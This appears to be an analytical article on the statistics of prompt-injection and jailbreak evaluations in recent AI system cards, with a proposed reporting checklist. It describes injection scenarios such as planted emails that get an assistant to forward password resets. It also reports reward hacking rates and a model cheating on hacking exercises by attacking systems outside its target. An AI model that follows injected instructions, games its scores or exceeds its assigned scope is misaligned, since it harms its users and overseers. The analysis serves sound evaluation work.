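Anthropic's computer-use test for Opus 5 has only 14 scenarios. The table below gives the results without safeguards, with exact intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | 95% interval for scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.2% to 34% |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 0.39% | 1 of 14 | 0.2% to 34% |
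| Mythos 5, with thinking | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 8% to 58% |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 8% to 58% |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 6.04% | 7 of 14 | 23% to 77% |
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 23% to 77% |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 6.21% | 9 of 14 | 35% to 87% |

The interval for Opus 5 runs from one vulnerable scenario in 500 to one in three. The attempt-level rate is also uncertain, despite the 2,800 attempts, because all of the roughly 15 successes against Opus 5 with thinking came from one scenario. Treating the attempts as independent would give an interval of about 0.3 to 0.9 percent, which is too narrow. If one in 14 of all possible scenarios is vulnerable in this way, a new random set of 14 would contain no vulnerable scenarios 35 percent of the time, and the published rate could then have been zero.

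With probes added, the measured attack success rate against Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.39 to 0.43 percent. Anthropic explains in the card that this is one extra success in 2,800 attempts and "not distinguishable from noise".

Reported improvements call for the same caution. With thinking enabled, the success rate was 0.54 percent without probes and 0.25 percent with them, or about 15 successes and seven. If the probes had no effect and the attempts were independent, 22 successes would still split at least this unevenly about 13 percent of the time. This row of the table is therefore weak evidence that probes help, though they may well do so.

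### Comparing models on the same scenarios

The intervals for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 with thinking overlap, but a paired test may still find a difference because both models faced the same 14 scenarios. Scenarios with the same result for both models don't show which is safer, so McNemar's test uses only those where the results differed. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of those scenarios would be equally likely to favour either one.

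Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in seven scenarios and against Opus 5 in one. If that one was among the seven, the models differed in six scenarios, all in favour of Opus 5. If each of those scenarios were equally likely to favour either model, the probability of all six favouring the same one would be 2 × 0.5^6, or about 3 percent, which is below the conventional 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. If attacks instead succeeded against Opus 5 in a scenario where they failed against Opus 4.8, the models differed in eight scenarios, with seven favouring Opus 5. A split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 7 percent. The published totals fit both cases, so readers can't tell whether the difference is statistically significant unless Anthropic publishes the result for each scenario.

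For attempt-level rates, the tester can calculate an interval for the average paired difference between the models. The margin is about 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences, divided by the square root of the number of scenarios. A scenario that is hard to resist raises both models' rates, so subtracting one rate from the other removes much of the variation between scenarios. But with only 14 scenarios, the normal approximation behind the 1.96 is again unreliable.

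Readers of a system card can also make many comparisons at once. Anthropic's coding, computer-use and browser tables each list seven combinations of model and thinking setting, with and without safeguards. Comparing every pair of attempt-level rates in each table, separately for results with and without safeguards, makes 126 comparisons. Even if there were no real differences, about six would be expected to look significant at a 5 percent threshold.

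The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With two comparisons, a 5 percent threshold becomes 2.5 percent, and even the more favourable result for Opus 5 would no longer pass. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It tests the strongest result against the strictest threshold and relaxes the threshold for each later result. A developer can avoid most of the problem by naming one main comparison before running the test.

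### Which cards print error margins

The reporting of error margins varies even within a single model card. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI includes 95 percent confidence intervals in its table of static jailbreak tests and notes that a drop in one image-safety score is not statistically significant, but it gives no intervals in the text for its prompt-injection results.

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gives margins of error for many of its tests on harmful requests but none in its tables of prompt-injection attacks. Those tables show the best score in each column in bold, with a note that this doesn't account for the margin of error. Readers would have to calculate the margin themselves, and they can't estimate ρ exactly from the totals.

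A printed margin can also cover less uncertainty than readers expect. Opus 5 scored 91 percent in the conversations about election manipulation, with a margin of 4 points through the API and 5 points on claude.ai. The test ran 12 scenarios ten times each. Treating all 120 conversations as independent gives a margin of about 5 points, so the published margins apparently don't account for similarity between runs of the same scenario. If the correlation between those runs (ρ) were 0.3, the margin would be about 10 points. The published margins may be a fair guide to how much the score would change if Anthropic reran the same 12 scenarios, but not to how Opus 5 would do on new ones.

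### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Intervals are unhelpful when a developer cares about failures far rarer than the test could detect. By the rule of three, a developer would need 300,000 independent attempts without a success to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. Researchers have tried to predict such rare failures from much smaller tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a request the model usually refuses may still work occasionally. They estimate this probability for each request in a small test, and then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. The worst request in 1,000 will generally be more dangerous than the worst in 100. To extend the pattern, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, the following relationship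 is approximately a straight line:

log(share of requests with a higher score) = a × score + b

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict, for example, the worst request in 90,000.

The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst-case probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes tested, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a large error for a deployer estimating costs, but a forecast that accurate can still distinguish a failure expected every day from one expected every few years.

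In most of these experiments, the researchers forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the forecasts don't cover users who change their behaviour after release or attackers who adapt to the model.

A related problem is to predict success within many attempts from a test with fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of 159 harmful requests that would succeed within 1,000. Applying the simple formula for repeated attempts to each request separately gives too low an answer, because a request with no success in 100 attempts counts as one that can never succeed. Feng and colleagues instead assume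 that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve that allows many values close to zero. The share of requests that remain unbroken then shrinks in a regular way:

unbroken after N attempts ≈ unbroken after n attempts × (n ÷ N)^α

The test results determine α. If 40 percent of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20 percent will remain after 1,000.

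Across 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge, the predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. In the worst case, the method predicted 82.5 percent when the true rate was 88.6 percent. These are good results, but the true success rates were all above 70 percent. The formula also implies that every request will eventually succeed, so it would overstate the risk if some scenarios are immune. If nothing has succeeded yet on a system, there is no data to estimate α from.

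Developers can also make rare failures easier to observe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

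The same study shows why such estimates matter. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 plain harmful requests when each was asked once, but to 74 percent when each was asked 10,000 times. False alarms by the judge, which accumulate over repeated answers, could account for part of the increase. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. Rewording a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

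### Six thousand failed emails

Fernando Irarrázaval challenged the public to steal a secret by email from an AI assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at 3 ÷ 6,000, or 0.05 percent per attempt.

That limit applies only to similar attempts on a similar assistant. Every participant attacked the same set-up, with one secret and standing instructions not to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. Because the challenge tested only one assistant, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the share of assistants that such a crowd could break, which rules out very little. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks on the same model usually succeeded within 200 attempts.

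Willison (2026) took the result as a sign that developers' training against prompt injection is working. He still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. His caution is statistically justified, because an interval accounts only for chance variation among attackers like those who took part, and volunteers in an online challenge are not a random sample of the people who might attack a company. In Gray Swan's competition, a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and a sample can easily miss such rare attackers.

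Attackers also improve, and the 6,000 failures say nothing about how often a method invented next month will succeed.

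## Summary figures and comparisons between models

A system card can contain dozens of attack success rates, but a launch announcement or headline usually has room for only one, so the choice matters. Gray Swan invited the public to attack 50 AI agents, and Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives both a success rate of 100 percent and a rate of one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4 percent. Both can be correct, because the first presumably counts agents that somebody eventually broke and the second counts conversations.

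### Averages, ratios and scales

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gives separate rates for coding, computer use and the browser. A reader who wanted one number could average the three rates or divide all successful attempts by all attempts. The last two columns below show both results for models with thinking on and no safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Average of the three | All attempts pooled |
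|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% |

Mythos 5 has a pooled attack success rate of 3.7 percent, but attacks in the browser succeed almost 30 percent of the time. The pooled rate is so much lower because Anthropic made 8,000 attempts in coding and only 1,290 in the browser, proportions unrelated to how a customer uses the model. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 have nearly the same pooled rate but different weak spots. If the email assistant works through a browser, the firm should compare the two models' browser rates and ignore their pooled rates.

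A ratio between two models' attack success rates doesn't show how large the rates are. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark is ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. The rates are 20.0 and 2.0 percent, so the gap is also large in absolute terms. But rates of 0.02 and 0.002 percent would give the same ratio, and that difference would matter to few deployers. The ratio also depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt, the rates are 3.1 and 0.2 percent, which makes Sol about 15 times as vulnerable.

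Anthropic reports the rates alongside its ratio. In the introduction to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI claims that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but gives neither rate. The share blocked could have risen from 9 to 90 percent or from 0.1 to 1 percent. Some of the increase may be false alarms, because "potentially harmful" activity includes legitimate work and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards create friction for harmless users.

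The same improvement can look large or small depending on whether it is reported as robustness or attack success. In one table of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives robustness scores for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. The score rose from 0.971 for GPT-5.2 to 0.998 for GPT-5.4, an increase of less than 3 percent. As an attack success rate, the same change is a fall from 2.9 to 0.2 percent, a drop of more than 90 percent. OpenAI reports attack success for the next test in the chapter, which uses GPT-Red, so readers have to switch from looking for high numbers to low ones.

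### Three tests, three rankings of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The table compares them on three tests of indirect injection. The second row shows attack success rates converted from OpenAI's robustness scores.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | Most resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, per attempt (OpenAI) | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% | Luna |
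| Known attacks in search and function calling (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% | Terra |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts (Anthropic) | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% | Sol |

Each model comes first once, and the order on the Gray Swan benchmark is the exact reverse of the order against GPT-Red.

The number of attempts probably doesn't explain why Luna went from first to last, although it is the most obvious difference between those two tests. Attacks on Luna succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9 percent of the time. If the attempts were independent, the average single-attempt rate must have been at least 3.8 percent. Sol's was 3.1 percent, so Luna would have been more vulnerable than Sol from the first attempt. If the attacker never reuses an attack, Luna's minimum is nearer 3 percent, so this conclusion is likely but not certain. Terra's minimum is only 2.4 percent with independent attempts,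 so Terra may have done better than Sol on a single attempt and worse over 15.

Only 0.83 percentage points separate Luna from Sol in OpenAI's test, so chance could account for the order. OpenAI does not state the number of queries in its description of the test. With 1,000 independent queries to each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 points. With 10,000, it would be about 0.5 points, and the difference would be statistically significant. The 24-point gap on the Gray Swan benchmark is much larger, but it is based on 28 scenarios, and Luna's rate alone could have a margin of error of up to 18 points. Results for each scenario would allow a paired comparison, which would probably narrow the margin of error on the gap.

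Another difference is that GPT-Red can tailor an attack to its target, whereas the Gray Swan benchmark replays attacks that people wrote against other models. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. If that training affected Luna most, Luna would do well against GPT-Red and badly against unfamiliar attacks, as it did. OpenAI based its scenarios on those in Gray Swan's competition, so this conjecture is more plausible than the idea that the two tests used unrelated tasks.

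Safeguards may also have contributed. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the public endpoints that customers use. OpenAI says that Sol and Terra have new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer, but it doesn't mention Luna in this context. The classifiers focus on sensitive domains such as cybersecurity, so an instruction to forward sales figures probably wouldn't trigger them, but one to compromise a computer might. Reasoning effort may also have differed between the tests, since all models in the Gray Swan test used extended thinking and OpenAI's description of its test doesn't specify a setting.

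The evidence against Luna is stronger than the evidence for it, because Luna came last in two of the three tests and the test it won used an attacker that had helped to train Luna. Terra did better than Sol in both of OpenAI's tests, but Sol did better in the one with outside attackers, so the order of those two remains unclear. A firm choosing between Sol and Terra for its email assistant would do better to test both with its own tools and instructions than to rely on these rankings.

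### How fair the Gray Swan benchmark is

Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security, following the method of its earlier competition. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. The attacker tries to cause actions that the user cannot undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The table shows the rates Anthropic reports.

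| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Every model faced attacks from the same set of 1,130, about 40 per scenario, which removes many of the differences that make other comparisons unreliable. But the organisers chose attacks that had worked on several of the models in the competition. This raises the success rates above those for a typical attack and leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness only one model has. A model with an unusual weakness may therefore look safer than it is, especially against an attacker who can adapt.

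The selection is also unfair to models that took part in the competition, because participants wrote attacks specifically for them. For this reason, Anthropic warns that results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable. A model closely related to one that took part could also do worse if it shares the same weaknesses, or better if its developer has since trained it on the attacks that worked.

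Safeguards cannot explain Anthropic's lead, because its models ran without additional safeguards, while its competitors' public endpoints may have had some. If they did, the competitors' models would probably have done worse without them than the table shows. The table still mixes two kinds of measurement, so it does not show how the products compare.

Anthropic chose to publish these results, and a company is more likely to publish a comparison it wins. Other developers' involvement offers some protection. Three people from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and 11 from Meta co-wrote the paper on the original competition (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026), so these companies know the method well enough to dispute a misuse of it. OpenAI later reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark in its own card for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that it accepts the approach.

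Even among Anthropic's models, the ranking depends on the test. Sonnet 5 was the weakest of the four Claude models on the IPI benchmark but the strongest in the browser test without safeguards. Mythos 5 was second best on the benchmark but far behind Sonnet 5 in the browser test. The table is good evidence that Opus 5 resists reused human attacks better than Sol does, but it cannot show which model would best withstand an attacker who studies the model.

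### When developers replace a benchmark

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic retired Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark for this reason, because its models had been at or near the maximum for several releases. It replaced the benchmark with IPI, which covers computer use and shows differences between models after fewer attempts. OpenAI's Connectors test is also saturated. Its score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI kept the test in the GPT-5.6 card and added the GPT-Red results to complement it.

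A perfect score on a saturated test is weak evidence of security, because it shows only that the model resisted the attacks in that test. Sol scored 1.000 on Connectors, but some attacks from GPT-Red and Gray Swan still succeeded against it.

Replacing a saturated benchmark is sensible, but it makes progress harder to track. In November 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6 percent of the time within ten attempts on the old benchmark. Eight months later, the rate for Opus 5 was 2.0 percent within 15 attempts on the new one. Because the scenarios and attacks had changed, the true improvement could be much higher or lower than the seventeenfold difference between these rates. Only results from the same benchmark can be compared reliably. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 on the new benchmark, where the rate fell from 5.5 percent for that model to 2.0 percent for Opus 5, one generation later.

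OpenAI's card has a similar gap. On the harder set of attacks for search and function calling, the table has scores for GPT-5.4 (0.697) and Sol (0.910), but only a dash for GPT-5.5, the model Sol replaced. A reader can't tell whether the improvement came with Sol or earlier.

Smaller changes can also make scores from different cards hard to compare. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests and renamed its violence category "gore". It also compares new models with the latest versions of older models, whose scores may differ from those published at launch. OpenAI therefore advises readers to compare only scores in the same table.

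Sometimes a test is missing from a model card because it wasn't ready in time. Anthropic's previous cards included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly. The company was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card, and promised to add the results later. Until it does, the card lacks the most direct evidence of how Opus 5 withstands skilled human attackers.

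Dziemian says that Gray Swan plans to hold recurring competitions and update its benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and models. This should delay saturation, but each update will be a different test. The chart in the Opus 5 card is labelled "Q1 2026", and anyone who quotes a rate from it should include that label. Developers could preserve the trend by running both the old and new benchmarks for one release, with at least two older models on both.

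### From system card to headline

The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection comes from one row of Anthropic's browser table. That row covers a test of Opus 5 in Claude Cowork with auto mode on, where professional red teamers' attacks failed in all 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The headline names the model and mentions the browser, but omits the product, auto mode and the number of attempts.

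If the headline leaves out auto mode, it gives the model sole credit for a result that depended on the safeguards. Without them, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 3.70 percent, which is too high to call the problem solved. The safeguards also reduced the rate to zero for Mythos 5, which was far less resistant on its own. A customer who read the headline and then built a browser agent on the API would get the model without those safeguards.

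Anthropic itself made no such claim. In the same card, it describes prompt injection as one of its highest priorities and says it continues to strengthen its safeguards. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* is more explicit, stating that no detector catches every injection attempt. For that reason, Google also uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which links its agent can open and where it can send data.

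A slightly longer but more accurate headline would have been that no known attack got past Anthropic's strongest safeguards in its browser test.

### What the developers disclose

Anthropic's Opus 5 card has the most usable injection tables of the recent documents considered here. For each surface, it reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of broken scenarios, with and without safeguards, as well as the number of attempts. Readers can therefore recalculate most of the rates, but they cannot make a paired comparison between models because the card has no results for individual scenarios.

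OpenAI discloses more about its attackers. It separates direct from indirect injection, plots jailbreak resistance against the attacker's budget and, for GPT-6 Astra, says which attackers it excluded from training. It also acknowledges the limits of its jailbreak test, calling the GPT-5.6 results "directional rather than definitive". But it mostly reports averages for injection, so readers can't tell whether the failures come from many scenarios or a few.

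Google splits its disclosures for Gemini 4 Argon between two documents, which the blogger thezvi describes in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Google updated the model card on 13 October 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about five pages on jailbreak resistance, divided between cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm, and separate sections on independent external testing in several areas.

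The report is long but not easy to interpret. thezvi complains that he had no way to tell what some scores meant. The model card says that red team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", and the report's summary says that Argon resisted injection in "most test scenarios", which could mean any rate above 50 percent. thezvi also accuses Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always looks better. His clearest example concerns flattery of users, not attacks. If he is right, readers can't tell from such a comparison whether Argon is worse than the older model that was left out. He still considers Argon's resistance to injection world class.

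At the first, restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon, Google called it its most resilient model yet against indirect prompt injection, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. When Google opened the model to the public two weeks later, Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reported that it follows injected instructions in 0.7 percent of cases. To interpret this figure, a deployer would need to know whether a "case" is an attempt or a scenario, and whether the tests included the classifiers and link rules in Google's products.

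The recent figures quoted so far for Meta and xAI come from outsiders. Anthropic published the 16.5 percent rate for Muse Spark, and FAR.AI found the $58 universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Outside tests are useful because the developer doesn't decide whether they are published. But they are a poor substitute for the developer's own tests, because outsiders normally can't switch a product's safeguards on and off or see which attacks the model was trained on.

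### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from different developers on 17 benchmarks. The news site iAfrica lists prompt injection, manipulative design, excessive output and ideological bias among their subjects. Another is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task.

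Google's newest models had the lowest prompt-injection success rates. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Two models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, had the highest. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

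Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward hacking rate of 62.8 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An overall hazard score for each company would hide this difference.

Some outlets that repeated the injection results left out the number of attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* explains that 2.3 percent is the probability of a compromise across 15 different attacks. Fakti.bg calls the same figure an "attack success rate" and doesn't mention the 15. If Google's 0.7 percent is a single-attempt rate, the rate within 15 attempts could be as high as 10 percent, and the tracker's 2.3 percent would be the better result. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts might instead conclude that independent testers found Argon three times as vulnerable as Google had admitted.

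The reward hacking results changed even more. Gray Swan used 25 test scenarios. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* described these as "ordinary tasks" and concluded that two of the models cheat in more than half of all tasks. It is an Austrian news report based on a German report of a TechCrunch article. Testers choose such scenarios because they offer an opportunity to cheat, which most everyday tasks do not. The 0.8 percent figure also can't be a share of the 25 scenarios, since that would be a fifth of one scenario. It must come from repeated runs or partial scoring.

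The tracker solves one of the main problems with system cards, because the same tester chooses the benchmarks and publishes the results for every company. A developer can't omit a bad result or compare its new model only with the older one that makes it look best. But small differences at the top mean little, and 2.3 and 2.5 percent should count as a tie. The tracker's figures also don't continue the series in Anthropic's card. Opus 5's rate of 2.0 percent in that card in July doesn't show that it is safer than Argon unless both were tested on the same edition of the benchmark.

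Comparisons between open and closed models need particular care. A company that serves its model through an API can add safeguards that a downloaded model lacks, and these could account for part of the gap in attack success rates. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, argues that an open model's default behaviour is what matters to a firm that runs it on its own machines. That is true if the firm adds no protection, but a firm that plans to add filters needs to know how well the model and filters work together.

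Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also sells testing and protection to companies that use AI, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's own model ranked last on injection, which is some evidence that the partnership did not soften the results. Nick Winter, a senior vice president at Gray Swan, says the field needs evidence that can be "verified and challenged". Publishing every attack would let outsiders check the results, but developers could then train on the attacks, and the benchmark would soon saturate.

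The tracker's independence is also limited because much of the other evidence comes from the same firm, Gray Swan. It ran the competition behind the IPI benchmark, supplied the automated attacker that Anthropic uses to test coding and computer use, and provided the outside injection test in OpenAI's Astra card. If Gray Swan's methods miss some kind of attack, the reported success rates could all be too low, and their agreement would wrongly look like confirmation. Rankings from a second organisation with its own attackers would be a much better check than another Gray Swan benchmark.

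## What a safety evaluation section should contain

A firm choosing a model for its email assistant can't interpret an attack success rate without knowing how the developer ran the test. The developer already has nearly all of this information, and can write an honest evaluation section mostly by reporting it next to the rate. None of the 14 items below requires revealing an attack.

### The specification

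| Item | What to print | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Exact version, thinking setting, standing instructions and tools | A rate for one setting applies to all of them |
| Threat model | Who attacks, what they want, what they can see and change, and how often they may try | A model that resists a casual attacker resists an expert |
| Surface | A separate result for each kind of product or tool | A low rate in coding also holds in the browser |
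| Source and date of attacks, and overlap with training | Who or what wrote the attacks, when, against which model, and whether the developer trained on similar ones | Resistance to familiar attacks predicts resistance to new ones |
| Scenarios and attempts | Both counts | A thousand attempts at ten scenarios are a thousand independent tests |
| Success criterion and judge error | The scoring rule, the treatment of partial success, and the judge's error rates on this model | Every counted success was harmful, and every counted failure was harmless |
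| Rates by attempt, by scenario and within several k | All of these rates, from the same test | An attacker who keeps trying succeeds no more often than one who tries once |
| Safeguards on and off | Both rates, with the version of the safeguards and the default setting | Customers who build on the API get the product's protection |
| Intervals | A 95 percent interval that allows for repeated attempts at the same scenario | No observed successes means that no attack can succeed |
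| Usefulness and false alarms | Harmless tasks completed and harmless actions blocked, under the same settings | A system that refuses to work is secure |
| Worst scenario | The kind of scenario and its success rate | A low average means a low rate everywhere |
| Who ran the test and who paid | The tester, the funder, the access the tester had, and who could stop publication | Every outside test is independent |
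| Known gaps | Attackers and surfaces nobody tested, and tests still to come | Everything the section omits is safe |
| Change log | The date, the old and new values, and the reason | The model changed, when only the measurement did |

The date of the attacks can greatly affect the success rate. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time. In September, OpenAI reported 27.0 percent for the same model and number of attempts. Anthropic's figure is based on 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of the year, and OpenAI's on 1,810, some of them from April. The newer attacks may explain the whole difference, although the model's settings may also have differed.

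The same comparison shows why safeguards need their own row. OpenAI reports a rate of 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, but doesn't specify in its description whether Sol had them too. If Sol didn't, some of Astra's lead could come from the safeguards.

OpenAI labels its settings more clearly elsewhere in the Astra card, in a test of harmful mistakes in simulated workplaces. Sol made such mistakes in 18.8 percent of cases on its own and in 8.0 percent with a policy telling it when to ask the user for confirmation. The table marks the second setting as the default for users, so a deployer can see which rate applies.

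A developer with several safeguards should ideally report test results for each safeguard separately and for all of them together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that separate tests show which component is weak. Combined tests give a better picture of ordinary use and can reveal weaknesses that no component has on its own.

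The Astra card also describes the limits of one of its tests well. Models working on very hard hacking exercises could cheat by attacking systems outside the assigned target. Sol did so in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test involved only two planted services, so Astra's result is limited evidence of how it would behave on other tasks.

### "Resists 99 percent of injections", rewritten

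Suppose a developer claims that its email assistant "resists 99 percent of injections", based on a matched test with 50 scenarios. Each scenario has a goal that neither employees nor outsiders may authorise. Red teamers wrote 20 attack texts per scenario, half as an employee's message and half as an email from outside. The developer ran every text both ways, which made 1,000 direct and 1,000 indirect attempts. With safeguards on, 20 of the 2,000 attempts succeeded, or 1 percent.

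An honest section would replace the sentence with a table and a paragraph.

| Test | Safeguards | Success within 1 attempt | Within 5 attempts | Scenarios broken in 20 attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | On | 0.4% | 1.9% | 3 of 50 (1% to 17%) |
| Direct | Off | 1.2% | 4.7% | 5 of 50 (3% to 22%) |
| Indirect | On | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6 of 50 (5% to 24%) |
| Indirect | Off | 7.0% | 16.9% | 14 of 50 (16% to 42%) |

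> In June 2026, the developer tested version 3.2 of the email assistant with its default settings. An attack counted as successful if the assistant carried out the forbidden action, whether or not the user could have noticed. With the default safeguards on, planted emails succeeded in 1.6 percent of attempts and at least once in 6 of 50 scenarios. In the worst scenario, where an outsider tries to have a password reset message forwarded, 8 of 20 attempts succeeded. Customers who use the model through the API do not get these safeguards, and planted emails succeeded against the model alone in 7.0 percent of attempts. The safeguards wrongly interrupted 8 of 200 harmless tasks, and the assistant completed 180 tasks with them on, down from 186 without them. A program identified the successes and a person confirmed each one. People read 600 randomly chosen attempts that the program had marked as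 failures and found no missed successes, so up to about 0.5 percent of the marked failures could still be successes. The developer ran and paid for the test, and had trained the model on earlier attacks by the same red teamers. Nobody tested attachments, calendar invitations or attackers who revise their texts after seeing the assistant's response.

The original claim was arithmetically correct, but it combined two kinds of attack and applied only with safeguards on. Without them, the same calculation would have given about 96 percent. The claim also did not show the scenario in which attacks succeeded 40 percent of the time. A firm could respond to that result immediately by blocking the assistant's access to password reset messages.

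The table could still mislead a reader who compared the first and third rows. With safeguards on, planted emails succeeded four times as often as employees' messages, but the difference was only 1.2 percentage points. If two scenarios accounted for three quarters of that difference, its margin of error would be about 1.3 points, so it could be due to chance. The developer should report the paired difference with its margin of error, and shouldn't claim on this evidence that the protected assistant is more vulnerable to outsiders than to employees.

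### What the European code requires

The most detailed official text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies sign the code voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

Signatories must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking given as an example. Their tests must match the skill of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing. They must also normally use outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially. A testing firm that earned much of its income from one developer might not qualify, so every developer has good reason to disclose who paid for its evaluations.

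The signatory generally has to send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on sale. The report contains all the test results relevant to the most serious risks and explains how the developer ran and scored the tests. It compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. It also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which would let the AI Office check some of the judge's verdicts.

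The chapter doesn't specify a number of attempts or a way to count them. For model theft, it describes one class of outside attacker as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. It has no comparable description of a jailbreaker, so each signatory chooses how strong an attacker to simulate.

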